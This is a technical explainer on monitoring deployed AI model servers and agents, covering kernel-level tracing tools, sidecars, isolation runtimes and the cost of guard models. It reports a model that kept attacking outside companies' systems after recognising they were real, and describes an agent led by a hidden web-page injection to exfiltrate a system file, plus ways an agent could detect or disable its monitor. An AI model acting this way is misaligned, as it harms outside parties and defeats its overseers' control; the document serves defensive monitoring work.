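Suppose the agent receives an answer with an instruction to run `pytest tests/login.py`, and 80 milliseconds later a child process of the agent starts `pytest` with that file name. All three clues (ancestry, timing and arguments) match. If the test program then opens a password file that was not in the answer, ancestry still connects the event to the agent, but its arguments do not match the answer.

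Finally, AgentSight sends the joined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and gets back an explanation and a confidence score. The analysis is out-of-band, so it can raise an alert only after the action has happened.

Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the clues "definitively establish" cause and effect, because timing is poor evidence on a busy machine. If the service in the running example finished ten answers a second and one shared process carried out all the tool calls, a 500-millisecond window would cover about five answers. AgentSight would then have to rely on matching arguments, and two users can easily ask for the same file.

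#### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
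| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The abstract reports an overhead of "less than 3%". The average was 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Three runs is also a small sample for an agent whose running time varies with the model's answers.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *AgentLoupe*, with five runs per task on a newer version of Claude Code. They measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on similar tasks. The average was again 2.9%, although the figures for individual tasks changed considerably. In the same tests, compilation appeared to run 0.1% faster with a reduced version of the team's own monitor than with no monitoring, presumably by chance. An operator can reasonably expect AgentSight to slow work of this kind by a few per cent, but should not read much into the differences between tasks.

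There is less evidence on detection. In the main case study, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project. While doing this, the agent read a web page containing hidden instructions and followed them, sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

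In two further cases, AgentSight exposed an agent that kept repeating a failing search and a team of six coding agents that delayed one another by locking shared files. These cases show that the joined record can help explain an incident. Zheng and colleagues did not test a varied set of attacks or report how the second model scored harmless runs, so the cases give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues point out that such text can mislead a model acting as a judge.

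### Agent-Warden: following a file from one process to another

AgentSight's use of ancestry also limits what it covers. Suppose an agent writes a settings file, and an hour later a backup program that was already on the machine reads it. AgentSight would not connect the two events, because the backup program is not a descendant of the agent and an hour is far longer than 500 milliseconds.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present a monitor for this situation. It tracks when processes start and end, and when they successfully read, write or rename regular files. Each process and file has a mark, which is 1 if Agent-Warden has connected it to the agent and 0 if it has not. When an event passes influence from a source to a target, the rule is

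new mark of target = old mark of target OR mark of source

In the example, the marks would change like this:

| Event | Agent | Script | File | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent starts a script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The script writes the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The backup program reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agent-Warden stores a file's mark with the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file does not remove the mark. When a process ends, Agent-Warden also passes the process's mark to the parent process, even if the parent never used the result.

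The rule never removes a mark from a process or file that still exists. If a log collector reads one marked file, the rule marks everything the collector writes afterwards. On a node with eight services, the marks could soon connect programs that have little to do with one another. A mark therefore means that the agent may have influenced a process or file, but it doesn't establish that any data passed from the agent to it.

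#### Assumptions, coverage and cost

Cui and colleagues treat the agent's software as untrusted, but trust the kernel, eBPF, the hardware and the privileged program that loads Agent-Warden. They also assume that an attacker has no kernel-level privileges. These assumptions are normal for a kernel monitor, but if they are wrong, the monitor's records are no longer dependable.

The researchers tested coverage with one predefined scenario, in which a script started by an agent wrote and renamed a file and an independent program later read it. They ran it 30 times with each of two methods of storing the marks, on each of two types of processor. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, a tool that records events from inside an application, lost track of the chain once it passed through the file. Agent-Warden therefore handles this known case reliably, but the test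 is little evidence of how it would handle others. It does not track prompts or network connections, so it would record that a program read a file but not that the program then sent the contents elsewhere.

In a synthetic workload that repeated process and file operations 1,000 times, Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time and between 0.6% and 3.7% to the processor time spent in the kernel. On the faster machine, the measured overheads of 0.2% and 1.1% were smaller than the variation between rounds.

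Bao and colleagues' monitor, AgentLoupe, combines the two approaches. It reads the conversation at the encryption library, gives each exchange with the model a number, and attaches that number to the processes, files and connections that follow. Each prompt gets a new number, which limits the spread of old ones. The overhead on the three tasks was 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one.

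### Recording an action does not settle whether it was harmful

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing tools separate attacks from normal work. The attacks changed an agent's memory, instructions or settings, which the agent also changes for legitimate reasons. The tools included Falco, a widely used open-source program that applies rules to system calls. Detectors that covered a broad range of the attacks also flagged a substantial part of the agents' normal activity, while more selective detectors covered only some kinds of attack.

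The tools had recorded the changes well enough but lacked the context needed to judge them, such as whether the user had asked for each change.

Rules work better when they target actions that are rarely legitimate. AgentSpy's general rules, which cover actions such as reading private keys, flagged four of the five types of attack that Bühler and colleagues tried and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. With only 50 runs, though, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true rate were 5%.

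### A model server compared with an agent's container

How useful system calls are depends on what runs in the container. Once the inference server in the running example has loaded the model, it should make only a few kinds of call, mostly to move data and pass work to the GPU. If it sends each token separately, that takes at least 5,000 calls a second, or 432 million a day, and recording them all would be pointless. That same day, it may start no new processes and open hardly any new files.

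An operator can therefore write a short list of what is normal and treat anything else as suspicious:

- The server runs no other program after start-up.
- It reads files only from the model's directory and a few system directories.
- It connects only to named internal addresses.

These rules come from how a server works rather than from measurements, so the operator should record a few days of normal operation before acting on them. Start-up can cause false alarms because the server may run a compiler to prepare code for the GPU. Kubernetes health checks can also cause them if they run a command inside the container, because each check then starts a process.

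For this kind of container, kernel monitoring mostly detects a compromised server, as in the earlier example of the tampered library. It provides almost no evidence about the model's behaviour.

New processes are normal in a container where an agent's tools run. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes how each of a coding agent's tool calls starts separate processes, whose resource needs vary widely. A compiler may use gigabytes of memory, while reading a file uses very little. No short list of permitted programs would cover this work, but the system calls are the main evidence of what the agent did.

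The monitor has to be on the right node, because the tools often run in a different container from the model. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly have a separate tool container for each request, while agents that search the web or answer questions from documents share one among many requests. A separate container's ID is enough to connect an event to a request. When requests share a container, the monitor has to work out which of several simultaneous requests caused the event, and AgentSight's clues are weakest in this case.

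### What remains invisible

The kernel's record does not show what the GPU computes. A system call to the GPU's driver may show that a process reserved memory or submitted work, but not what the data represents. Many GPU operations also need no system call of their own.

Developers use other tools to study the GPU. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a tool that uses an NVIDIA profiling interface to measure, every 20 milliseconds, how busy parts of the GPU are. *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) attaches eBPF programs to functions inside the inference software llama.cpp to time a model's individual operations, with less than 4% overhead. Both tools help explain why a server is slow, but they cannot distinguish an answer that gives the correct dose of medicine from one that gives ten times too much, because the server performs the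 same operations for both.

The system calls that a monitor normally records also don't reveal harmful text sent over a permitted connection. The inference server has to send answers to its users, and the record shows only a destination and a number of bytes, whether an answer is dangerous or harmless. An agent allowed to upload reports to a company's storage can upload confidential files there too. A monitor can read the text by copying it at the encryption library, but like any text monitor, it then needs a guard model or some other detector to judge the content.

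A node agent monitors only the kernel it runs on. If an AI agent's tools run on another company's servers, the local record shows the network connection to them but not what they do there. Some sandboxes also handle many system calls themselves, so the host's kernel never receives those calls.

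## How far apart should a monitor and its service be?

A monitor that runs close to its service can observe more of what the service does, but a crash, a memory shortage or an intruder is more likely to disable both. The table compares five distances.

| Distance | What the two share | What the monitor can read | One failure that removes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | Memory, files, credentials and user account | Text, token scores and activations | A crash of the process |
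| Same pod | The network address and the node; files and the process list if the operator allows it | Text that passes through it or that the server writes to a shared file | Removal of the pod |
| Same node | The kernel and the hardware | System calls and log output of every container | A kernel crash |
| Separate virtual machine, same hardware | The hardware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | Only what the service sends | A power failure |
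| Separate machine | The network, and often the cluster and the administrators' accounts | Only what the service sends | A faulty change that an administrator makes to both |

An intruder who controls the server process also controls any monitor inside it, and can make that monitor report that nothing is wrong. Disabling a sidecar normally requires a second weakness, and disabling a node agent normally requires control of the node. A monitor on a separate machine is safe until the intruder obtains credentials for that machine, which is one reason not to keep those credentials in the pod.

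Operators can also split a monitor, collecting data near the service but storing and judging it elsewhere. In the running example, a probe in the server process could score every token and send the scores to another machine each second. An intruder who later took over the server could fake new scores but could not change those already sent.

### Running out of memory

Suppose a model server needs 24 GB of ordinary memory and its container is limited to 32 GB. A monitor running inside the server's process leaks 0.1 GB every hour. After 80 hours the container reaches its limit, and the kernel kills the process, which stops both the monitor and the model server.

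If the same monitor runs in a sidecar with its own limit of 2 GB, the kernel kills it within 20 hours, but the model server keeps running. Requests that must pass through the monitor still wait until Kubernetes restarts it, which usually takes much less time than restarting the model.

The two containers are not fully independent, though. Kubernetes assigns one quality-of-service class to each pod. When a node runs short of memory, Kubernetes removes whole pods, and the class affects which ones it removes first. If the operator sets no memory limit for the sidecar, the pod can fall into a lower class, and the model server is then more likely to be among the first removed.

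Operators need to plan GPU memory separately. Kubernetes normally assigns a whole GPU to one container, so a guard model in a sidecar needs a second GPU or has to run on the CPU. Some operators configure two containers to share a GPU, but the usual control groups do not limit GPU memory, so either container can take memory that the other needs.

### What containers in a pod share

Containers in a pod always share a network address, so the model server can reach the monitor as easily as the monitor can reach the server. If the monitor has a control page for changing its rules, the page needs a password even though nobody outside the pod can open it. Kubernetes' network rules apply to whole pods, so if the operator allows the monitor to connect to a log store, the model server can connect to it too.

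Sharing storage is optional. If a sidecar reads the main program's log file from a shared volume, the operator can give the sidecar read-only access, but the main program must be able to write there. An intruder in the main program could therefore delete or rewrite lines that the sidecar has not yet sent elsewhere.

#### The process list

By default, each container has its own process list, according to *KEP-495*, the Kubernetes design document for sharing process lists. Setting `shareProcessNamespace: true` in the pod definition gives all the pod's containers one shared list. In an example from Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, a helper container with this setting and an added privilege lists the processes of a web server in the same pod, signals the server to restart a worker process, and reads its configuration file.

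A monitoring sidecar could use this access to notice a shell that someone has started in the model's container, or to stop the model server in an emergency. But it would miss many short-lived processes. If it reads the process list once a second, it has about a 5% chance of catching a command that runs for 50 milliseconds, whereas a node agent can record every process as it starts.

The service gets the same kind of access to the monitor. A program in the model's container could find the monitor in the process list, read its rules and passwords, or stop it. Only ordinary Unix permissions prevent this, so the two containers should run as different users, and the model server should not run as root. Even then, an AI agent whose tools run in the model's container could detect the monitor.

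The setting can also prevent a container from starting. A container's main process is normally number 1 in its own process list, but in a shared list another process has that number. Some programs won't start unless they are process 1.

For the model server in the running example, separate process lists are better if a node agent already covers the machine. A shared list is more useful for finding faults in a test environment, or where the operator cannot install a node agent.

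### When the kernel is shared

A node agent keeps running when a model server crashes, but one fault in the agent can leave every service on the node unmonitored. The release notes for version 0.44.0 of Falco, an agent that applies rules to system calls, report that missing network information could make Falco crash each time it started on nodes with a particular version of the container runtime. The notes don't suggest that the monitored services also stopped. If a node ran eight copies of the model service, all eight would have continued without this monitor.

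A shared kernel also limits how well a node agent is protected from intruders. An intruder who escapes the container and takes control of the kernel can switch off the agent's eBPF programs or falsify what they report. LinuxInsider reports, based on an interview with the founder of a company that sells stronger isolation, that frontier models have escaped from misconfigured containers in tests.

### Three stronger forms of isolation

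Operators who do not want a service to use the host's kernel directly can choose gVisor, Kata Containers or confidential computing. All three make it harder for a program in the container to reach the host, but they also prevent a monitor on the host from recording some or all of what the program does.

Switching to one of them can be as simple as setting one field. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running AI agents in isolation, supports both gVisor and Kata Containers through the `runtimeClassName` field in the pod definition. A model team that sets it may not realise that the security team's node agent can no longer record the service's system calls. An admission policy like the one described earlier could reject such a pod unless it has a monitor suited to that form of isolation.

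#### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it makes its own calls to the host when it needs to, and a filter on the host blocks all but a limited set of them.

A node agent can record the Sentry's calls, but those calls do not match the ones that the program in the container made. InfoQ (2022) reported that, for this reason, Falco could not monitor gVisor containers before version 0.32.1.

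gVisor can supply the missing records itself. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes a stream of events that covers all system calls and other important events, such as the start of a container. gVisor sends the stream to a process outside the sandbox (the isolated environment), and one such process can serve many sandboxes. The events can include full file paths and container IDs, and gVisor (2022) adds that they separate processes that someone started in the container from outside. That would help an investigator distinguish an engineer's shell from one that the inference server started. But the Sentry produces these events, so an intruder who took it over could presumably stop or falsify them.

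Fewer monitors can use the stream than before. Falco supported it from 2022, but its developers began to withdraw that support in version 0.43.0 and removed it in version 0.44.0, in 2026. They said that few people used it, that gVisor did not provide all the information that Falco's own kernel drivers do, and that the code was a burden to maintain. Version 0.44.0 will not start if the old gVisor settings are still in its configuration. Deleting them lets Falco run again, but it then has no record of what happens inside gVisor containers. Other tools still read the stream, including a commercial agent from Upwind.

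A model server also needs the GPU. gVisor passes GPU calls to NVIDIA's driver on the host with little change. Its developers call the overhead "negligible", which is plausible because the GPU does the same computation with or without gVisor, but their page gives no measurements. Other system calls take longer. If the 5,000 calls a second that send tokens to users each took an extra 2 microseconds (an illustrative figure), they would use an extra 10 milliseconds of processor time per second, or 1% of one core.

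Forwarding the calls creates a security risk, because a program in the container may be able to exploit a fault in NVIDIA's driver through gVisor. The developers therefore tell operators to keep the driver up to date. However, each gVisor release supports only certain driver versions, so an operator may have to update gVisor first.

#### Kata Containers

Kata Containers gives each pod its own lightweight virtual machine, with its own Linux kernel. A process called the Kata agent runs inside the virtual machine and, according to Red Hat, supervises the containers there. This supervision means managing the containers, so an operator should not count the agent as a security monitor.

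A node agent on the host can record the program that runs the virtual machine, how much processor time and memory it uses, and how much data it sends. The agent cannot record that a program inside the virtual machine started a shell or opened a file, because those system calls go to the virtual machine's own kernel.

The remedy is to run a second monitor inside the virtual machine. The operator has to build it into the virtual machine's image or add it to each pod as a sidecar with extra privileges, because a Kubernetes DaemonSet places its agents outside the virtual machines. If the monitor uses eBPF, the guest's kernel must support it. A node with eight such pods needs eight monitors instead of one, and each shares a kernel with the service it monitors.

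For GPU work, the operator hands the physical GPU over to the virtual machine, an arrangement called passthrough. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* describes a component that attaches all the GPUs on a node to a special driver for passthrough. The normal NVIDIA driver on the host no longer controls those GPUs, so a host tool that uses it cannot report their memory use or temperature. The operator has to run the tool inside the virtual machine instead.

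Passthrough can also limit how many services fit on a node. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires all the GPUs on a node to go to one virtual machine, so a node with eight GPUs could not run eight copies of the model service with one GPU each. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, which covers pods with encrypted memory, lists one physical GPU per pod as supported. The guides describe different set-ups, so the operator needs to check the rules for the exact combination of software and hardware.

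#### Confidential computing

Kata Containers protects the host from the service, but an administrator of the host may be able to read the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and decrypts data only while processing it. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a version that also protects data in the GPU.

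Arm's *Confidential Containers* places the pod and the helper processes it needs inside a protected area. It leaves the hypervisor, other pods and Kubernetes' control software outside and treats them as untrusted. A node agent is therefore untrusted too. It can still measure the volume and timing of network traffic, but a monitor that needs text, activations or system calls has to run inside the protected area.

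This protection conflicts with the methods described earlier for reading text. A gateway outside the protected area can check users' requests if it decrypts them, but then whoever runs the gateway can read them too. Similarly, if the server writes prompts to an ordinary log that the node collects, whoever runs the node can read them. A monitor inside the protected area could instead check the text and send out only a verdict, or encrypt its records for a recipient the customer trusts.

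One advantage of confidential computing for monitoring is that attestation can prove which software the protected area loaded before a customer sends the service any secrets. If the required software includes the monitor, the customer can refuse to use a service that starts without it. In NVIDIA's *Early Access* version of its software, the GPU also becomes ready for work only as part of attestation. Attestation at start-up does not show that the monitor is still working an hour later, so the operator also needs regular signals from it.

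NVIDIA released its support for confidential containers as a technology preview, which it defines as not for production use. The effect on speed depends partly on how much data moves between the processor and the GPU, because the system has to protect that data in transit. Requests and answers are small, but exporting the hidden states of all 32 layers would move much more data, 1.8 GB a second in the running example.

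An operator can measure how much any of the three forms of isolation slows the model server by sending the server the same 1,000 requests with and without that isolation and comparing the tokens per second.

### The monitor as a liability

A monitor can also give an intruder a way into the service. Node agents are the most valuable target because of their permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Containers share host process ID namespace misconfiguration detected in code* advises operators not to give containers access to the host's process list, because an intruder could use it to gain further privileges. Prowler's *Containers wishing to share host process ID namespace admitted* warns that this access can expose passwords and keys. Many node agents need this access, so an operator who enforces the rule has to exempt them.

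Every node normally runs the same agent, so a malicious update could also spread widely. At eight services per node, the 300 services in the running example would occupy 38 nodes, and one tampered image could give an attacker broad access to all 38 nodes.

Falco's developers have reduced some of these permissions. They also publish a program that installs and manages Falco in a Kubernetes cluster. In 2026 they withdrew part of that program's access to Kubernetes' stored secrets, which include passwords and keys. The program can still read secrets and change existing ones, so an intruder who controlled it could do considerable damage.

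A monitor that reads text or activations has fewer permissions than a node agent, but it may hold a lot of private data. A text monitor that records 2.4 GB a day and keeps its records for 30 days holds 72 GB of users' conversations. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's internal activity can also reveal the text it is processing, even when the model runs in a confidential virtual machine.

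Three limits reduce the damage that a compromised monitor can do:

- Give the monitor read-only access unless it has to block something. A sidecar that reads logs does not need to write to the shared volume, and a node agent that only raises alerts does not need permission to stop processes.
- Give each monitor narrow credentials. A sidecar should be able to add records to one log store, but not to read or delete records there. If each service's monitor has its own credentials, the operator can cancel one set without interrupting the other 299.
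- Send records off the machine at once. A monitor that sends them once a minute can lose the records of up to 600 requests when an intruder or a crash stops it, compared with about ten if it sends them every second.

An eBPF monitor is the hardest kind to limit to read-only access, because loading its programs requires high privileges even if they only record events. The operator can reduce the risk by loading them with a small privileged program and analysing the results with a separate, unprivileged one.

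### Two test environments that were not sealed off

In 2026 Anthropic and Google both disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing the models' cybersecurity skills in exercises that involve breaking into a fictional company's systems. Irregular, an outside company, ran the environments.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a failure of network isolation. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models did not have to break out of anything, so a separate kernel or encrypted memory would not have stopped them. The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems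 or customer data, and that boundary held.

Anthropic took up to three months to notice its three incidents, the earliest of which happened in April. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That day it found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, except for one organisation that it had not yet reached when it published its account. The two it did reach had not detected the activity themselves.

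The evidence had therefore survived, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look. Anthropic writes that three measures could have helped: monitoring the test logs in real time, checking all internet paths before the tests, and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It had also switched off its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring to measure what the models could do. The company says these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but it has not published a test of that claim.

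Sampling would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. If a monitor had examined one run in fifty at random, the chance that it would have included any of the six is

1 − (49/50)⁶ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. A network rule that covers every run is a better way to detect this kind of failure. In one of the runs, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, and a node agent with a list of permitted addresses could have raised an alarm at the first one outside it. An even simpler check is a small program in the test environment that tries to reach an outside address every minute and stops the test if it succeeds.

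Google's incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google's Gemini model had gained access to three companies' systems. Irregular said that internet access had been available unintentionally and that it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July, about two months or more after the incidents. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary because the three companies had suffered no harm.

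Irregular confirmed that the same security problems had led to the incidents at Google and other AI companies. An unnamed source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. The AI companies' systems were separate, but they all relied on one outside company's setup, so the same fault could affect all of them. Each AI company could have tested the network boundary instead of relying on a shared understanding of it.

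In Google's three cases, the model itself stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. One of Anthropic's models did the same, but another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised this and continued. An operator therefore cannot rely on the model to stop, and needs a control outside the model to cut the connection.

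## What does it take to run a monitor for every service?

Suppose an organisation runs 300 copies of the service in the running example, each in its own pod with one GPU. With four pods on a node (some earlier examples had eight), they need 75 nodes. Together the copies receive 3,000 requests a second, or about 259 million a day. Monitoring all of them takes processors, memory and possibly GPUs, and people have to keep the monitors up to date.

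### Processors and memory

The sizes in this table are assumptions.

| Monitor | Copies | Assumed size of each | Processor cores in total | Memory in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | 300 | 0.25 core, 256 MB | 75 | 77 GB |
| Node agent | 75 | 0.5 core, 512 MB | 37.5 | 38 GB |

The sidecars need twice as much CPU as the node agents because each node runs four sidecars. With two services per node, the totals would be equal. Monitoring both requests and system calls requires both sidecars and node agents, which together need 112.5 cores, or about 2% of the total if we also assume that each node has 64 cores.

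Istio's *Performance and Scalability* provides a rough check on the assumed sidecar size. At 1,000 requests a second, Istio's sidecar uses about 0.20 of a virtual processor core and 60 MB of memory, and its node proxy uses 0.06 of a core and 12 MB. A service in the running example receives ten requests a second, but a sidecar that relays each token separately handles about 5,000 small messages a second. A quarter of a core is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the assumed memory beyond Istio's 60 MB leaves room for rules and a small classifier.

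Kubernetes reserves the processor time a pod definition requests, even if the monitor doesn't use it. If measurements show that 0.1 core is enough, reducing the request frees 45 cores across the fleet. For clusters where some nodes run versions of Kubernetes that don't support native sidecars, the Kubernetes developers describe an injector that adds the monitor twice, once in the old form and once in the new, and leaves one copy idle. They call this wasteful because the cluster reserves resources for both copies. This fleet would then reserve 150 cores instead of 75.

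### Guard models dominate the bill

A guard model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights. Running one copy for each of 300 services takes 4.8 TB of GPU memory, as much as the weights of the 300 models being guarded. If each copy needs its own GPU, the number of GPUs doubles.

Services can share guard models instead. If one copy can check 100 requests a second, 30 copies can handle the average load, and their weights take up 480 GB.

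Whether a guard can check 100 requests a second depends on how much text it reads. A model of this size performs about 16 billion operations per token. For 100 prompts of 200 tokens, that is 320 trillion operations a second, about a third of an NVIDIA H100's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. Reading the 500-token answers as well raises the total to 1,120 trillion, which is more than one H100 can do. If the GPUs reach half their theoretical speed, the fleet needs nearly 70 copies of the guard to read both prompts and answers.

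| Arrangement | Copies | GPU memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| One guard per service | 300 | 4.8 TB |
| Shared guards that read prompts and answers | about 70 | 1.1 TB |
| Shared guards that read prompts only | 30 | 480 GB |
| Shared guards that read only the 8% of prompts a probe is unsure about | 3 | 48 GB |

The 8% comes from Google's tests of a cascade for Gemini, and the share could be very different for other traffic. An operator could reasonably give each service its own copy of a small classifier. The 38-million-parameter classifier in Red Hat's example has 76 MB of weights at two bytes per parameter, so 300 copies would take about 23 GB.

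### What sharing costs

A failure in shared guards can affect every service at once. If a faulty update disables all the guards for one minute, 180,000 requests go unchecked if the services fail open, or unanswered if they fail closed. A one-minute failure of a dedicated guard affects 600 requests. Operators can limit the damage by dividing the 30 copies into five groups, each for 60 services, and updating one group at a time. But each group then needs its own spare capacity, and a fault that takes days to appear can still reach all five.

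Sharing also creates queues. If requests arrive at random and the time per check also varies at random, the average delay at a single guard is

delay = average time for one check ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

For a check that takes 10 milliseconds, the delay is 20 milliseconds at 50% load, 50 at 80% and 200 at 95%. Guards that process requests in batches don't follow this formula exactly, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach full load. The 30 copies above have no spare capacity. Keeping the load at 80% would take 38 copies.

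One queue for all the copies helps when a few services are busy and others are quiet, but not when all the services get busy at once, such as when everyone starts work at nine o'clock. If traffic doubles to 6,000 requests a second, the 30 guards fall behind by 3,000 requests every second, and after ten seconds a new request waits about ten seconds for its check.

The third drawback is that unlike services may end up with the same policy. A medical service has to discuss doses of dangerous drugs, but a homework service for children may have good reason to refuse. Operators can set a separate threshold for each service or include the service's policy in a guard model's prompt. However, adding a 400-token policy to the check of a 200-token prompt triples the text the guard has to process, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. Someone also has to write and test up to 300 policies.

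### What mesh proxies add

There is more published evidence on the overhead of service-mesh proxies than on that of AI monitors. A monitor that relays traffic does much of the same work as a proxy, so the proxy measurements are a useful guide to its overhead.

In *Dissecting Overheads of Service Mesh Sidecars* (2023), Zhu, She and colleagues measured Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses. Across two benchmark applications and several configurations, Envoy increased latency by 27% to 269% and processor use by 42% to 163%. A 2022 preprint, *Dissecting Service Mesh Overheads*, reported lower maximums of 185% for latency and 92% for processor use, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the set-up.

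Zhu and colleagues also traced where the time went. With sidecars, one connection between two services becomes three: from the first service to its proxy, between the proxies, and from the second proxy to its service. Each proxy copies the data into its own memory and back out. When the proxies only relayed bytes, most of the overhead came from passing data between programs and writing it to the network. When they interpreted web requests, parsing accounted for 63% to 77% of the overhead. A monitor that reads prompts has to parse them, so the higher figures are more relevant to it.

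#### Sidecar and sidecar-less meshes

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, compared four meshes using mutual encryption, in which both services prove their identity. The server waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work. The table shows what each mesh added at 3,200 requests a second between two nodes. Latency is the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finished. Without a mesh, it was 0.22 seconds.

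| Mesh | Where the proxy runs | Added latency | Added cores, server side | Added memory, server side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Sidecar | 0.37 s | 0.74 | 173 MiB |
| Linkerd | Sidecar | 0.08 s | 0.15 | 55 MiB |
| Cilium | Node | 0.22 s | 0.03 | 94 MiB |
| Istio ambient | Node | 0.03 s | 0.24 | 97 MiB |

Bremler Barr and colleagues attribute much of Istio's delay to parsing, which its sidecar does by default. Encryption was not the main cause, because it added at most 3% to latency when the services did it themselves. Ambient mode's node proxy doesn't parse web requests, so its low figure is little help in estimating the overhead of reading prompts.

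Later comparisons disagree on which mesh is fastest:

- Linkerd (2025) tested its own mesh against both forms of Istio, with a proxy that parses requests added to ambient mode. At 2,000 requests a second, Linkerd's 99th percentile was 163 milliseconds lower than that of Istio's sidecar and 11.2 lower than ambient mode's. Linkerd's engineers threw out the two worst of five runs, which is a questionable choice in a test of the slowest requests. At 200 requests a second, their figures imply that Linkerd was about 3 milliseconds faster than no mesh at all, so small differences are probably noise.
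- *MANATEE* (2026), which presents a platform for testing radio-network software, reports that Istio's sidecar added 60% to 75% compared with no mesh. The extra delay was still well below one millisecond. Ambient mode was faster than the sidecar in both tests, and Cilium was faster than no mesh.
- Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026), in *Meshlib*, enforced 126 access rules across 37 services of a train-ticket application. Cilium had lower latency than Istio and Linkerd, but used more processor time than either at high load. When Cilium's proxy had to read web requests, latency and processor use were about three times as high as when it only relayed connections. All the tests ran on one eight-core machine.

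In all four comparisons, Istio's standard sidecar was slower than the sidecar-less designs. But Linkerd's lighter sidecar was faster than Cilium in one test and slower in another, so removing the sidecar is not enough to make a mesh fast. The work the proxy does on each request seems to matter more. *SequenceFI* (2026) describes a sidecar whose narrow job is to trigger faults for tests. Throughput with this sidecar was 97.3% of throughput with no proxy, and it used 41.5% as much processor time as Istio's sidecar. A monitor with a narrow job could be similarly light, although this sidecar did not run a classifier.

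For a single language model, the choice of mesh hardly affects users. Even the 0.37 seconds that Istio added under heavy load is less than 4% of a ten-second answer.

#### Delay along a chain of services

Small delays become more noticeable when services call one another. If a request passes through five services in turn, and each has a monitor that takes 20 milliseconds to check the request and another 20 to check the answer, the total is

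5 × (20 + 20) = 200 milliseconds

If the first service calls the other four at the same time, the added delay is only about 80 milliseconds, because the four sets of checks overlap. Occasional slow checks also affect more requests when services are chained. If each check has a 1% chance of being slow, a request that goes through ten checks has nearly a 10% chance of being delayed by at least one of them.

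Operators often check text only at the start and end of the chain, which reduces the delay to 40 milliseconds. These checks miss text that enters in the middle. If the third service retrieves a web page with hidden instructions, a check on the user's prompt cannot find them.

### Keeping 300 monitors up to date

#### Updates that reload the model

Kubernetes can update a sidecar in place, but operators usually change the pod template instead, which causes Kubernetes to replace the pods. Every model server then has to reload its 16 GB of weights, even though the model hasn't changed.

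Assuming a new pod takes two minutes to start, updating the fleet ten pods at a time takes an hour. Starting each new pod before stopping the old one requires ten spare GPUs. Without them, each service is down for two minutes and about 1,200 of its requests fail.

The usual remedy is to keep rules and thresholds outside the image, in a file or a central service that the monitor rereads while it runs, so the operator has to replace pods only when the monitor's code changes. But a mistaken rule can then reach all 300 services within seconds, so it is safer to send new rules to a few services first.

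Meshlib, a library built by Mostafaei and Van Liempd, checks requests inside a service instead of in Cilium's proxy. Each set of rules has a version number, and Cilium stops using the proxy only after the library confirms that it has installed the current version. When the library shuts down, Cilium returns the traffic to the proxy. Operators could replace an AI monitor the same way, keeping the old one in the request path until the new one confirms that it has installed its rules. The published tests measured speed and resource use, but not whether any request went unchecked during these switches.

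#### A new model with an old probe

A model team may release a new version of its model without telling the team that maintains the probe, and the probe's scores may then be unreliable. Guard models can also become less reliable, because a threshold chosen for the old version's answers may not suit the new version's. If the new version writes longer answers with more warnings about danger, the guard may flag many more harmless answers.

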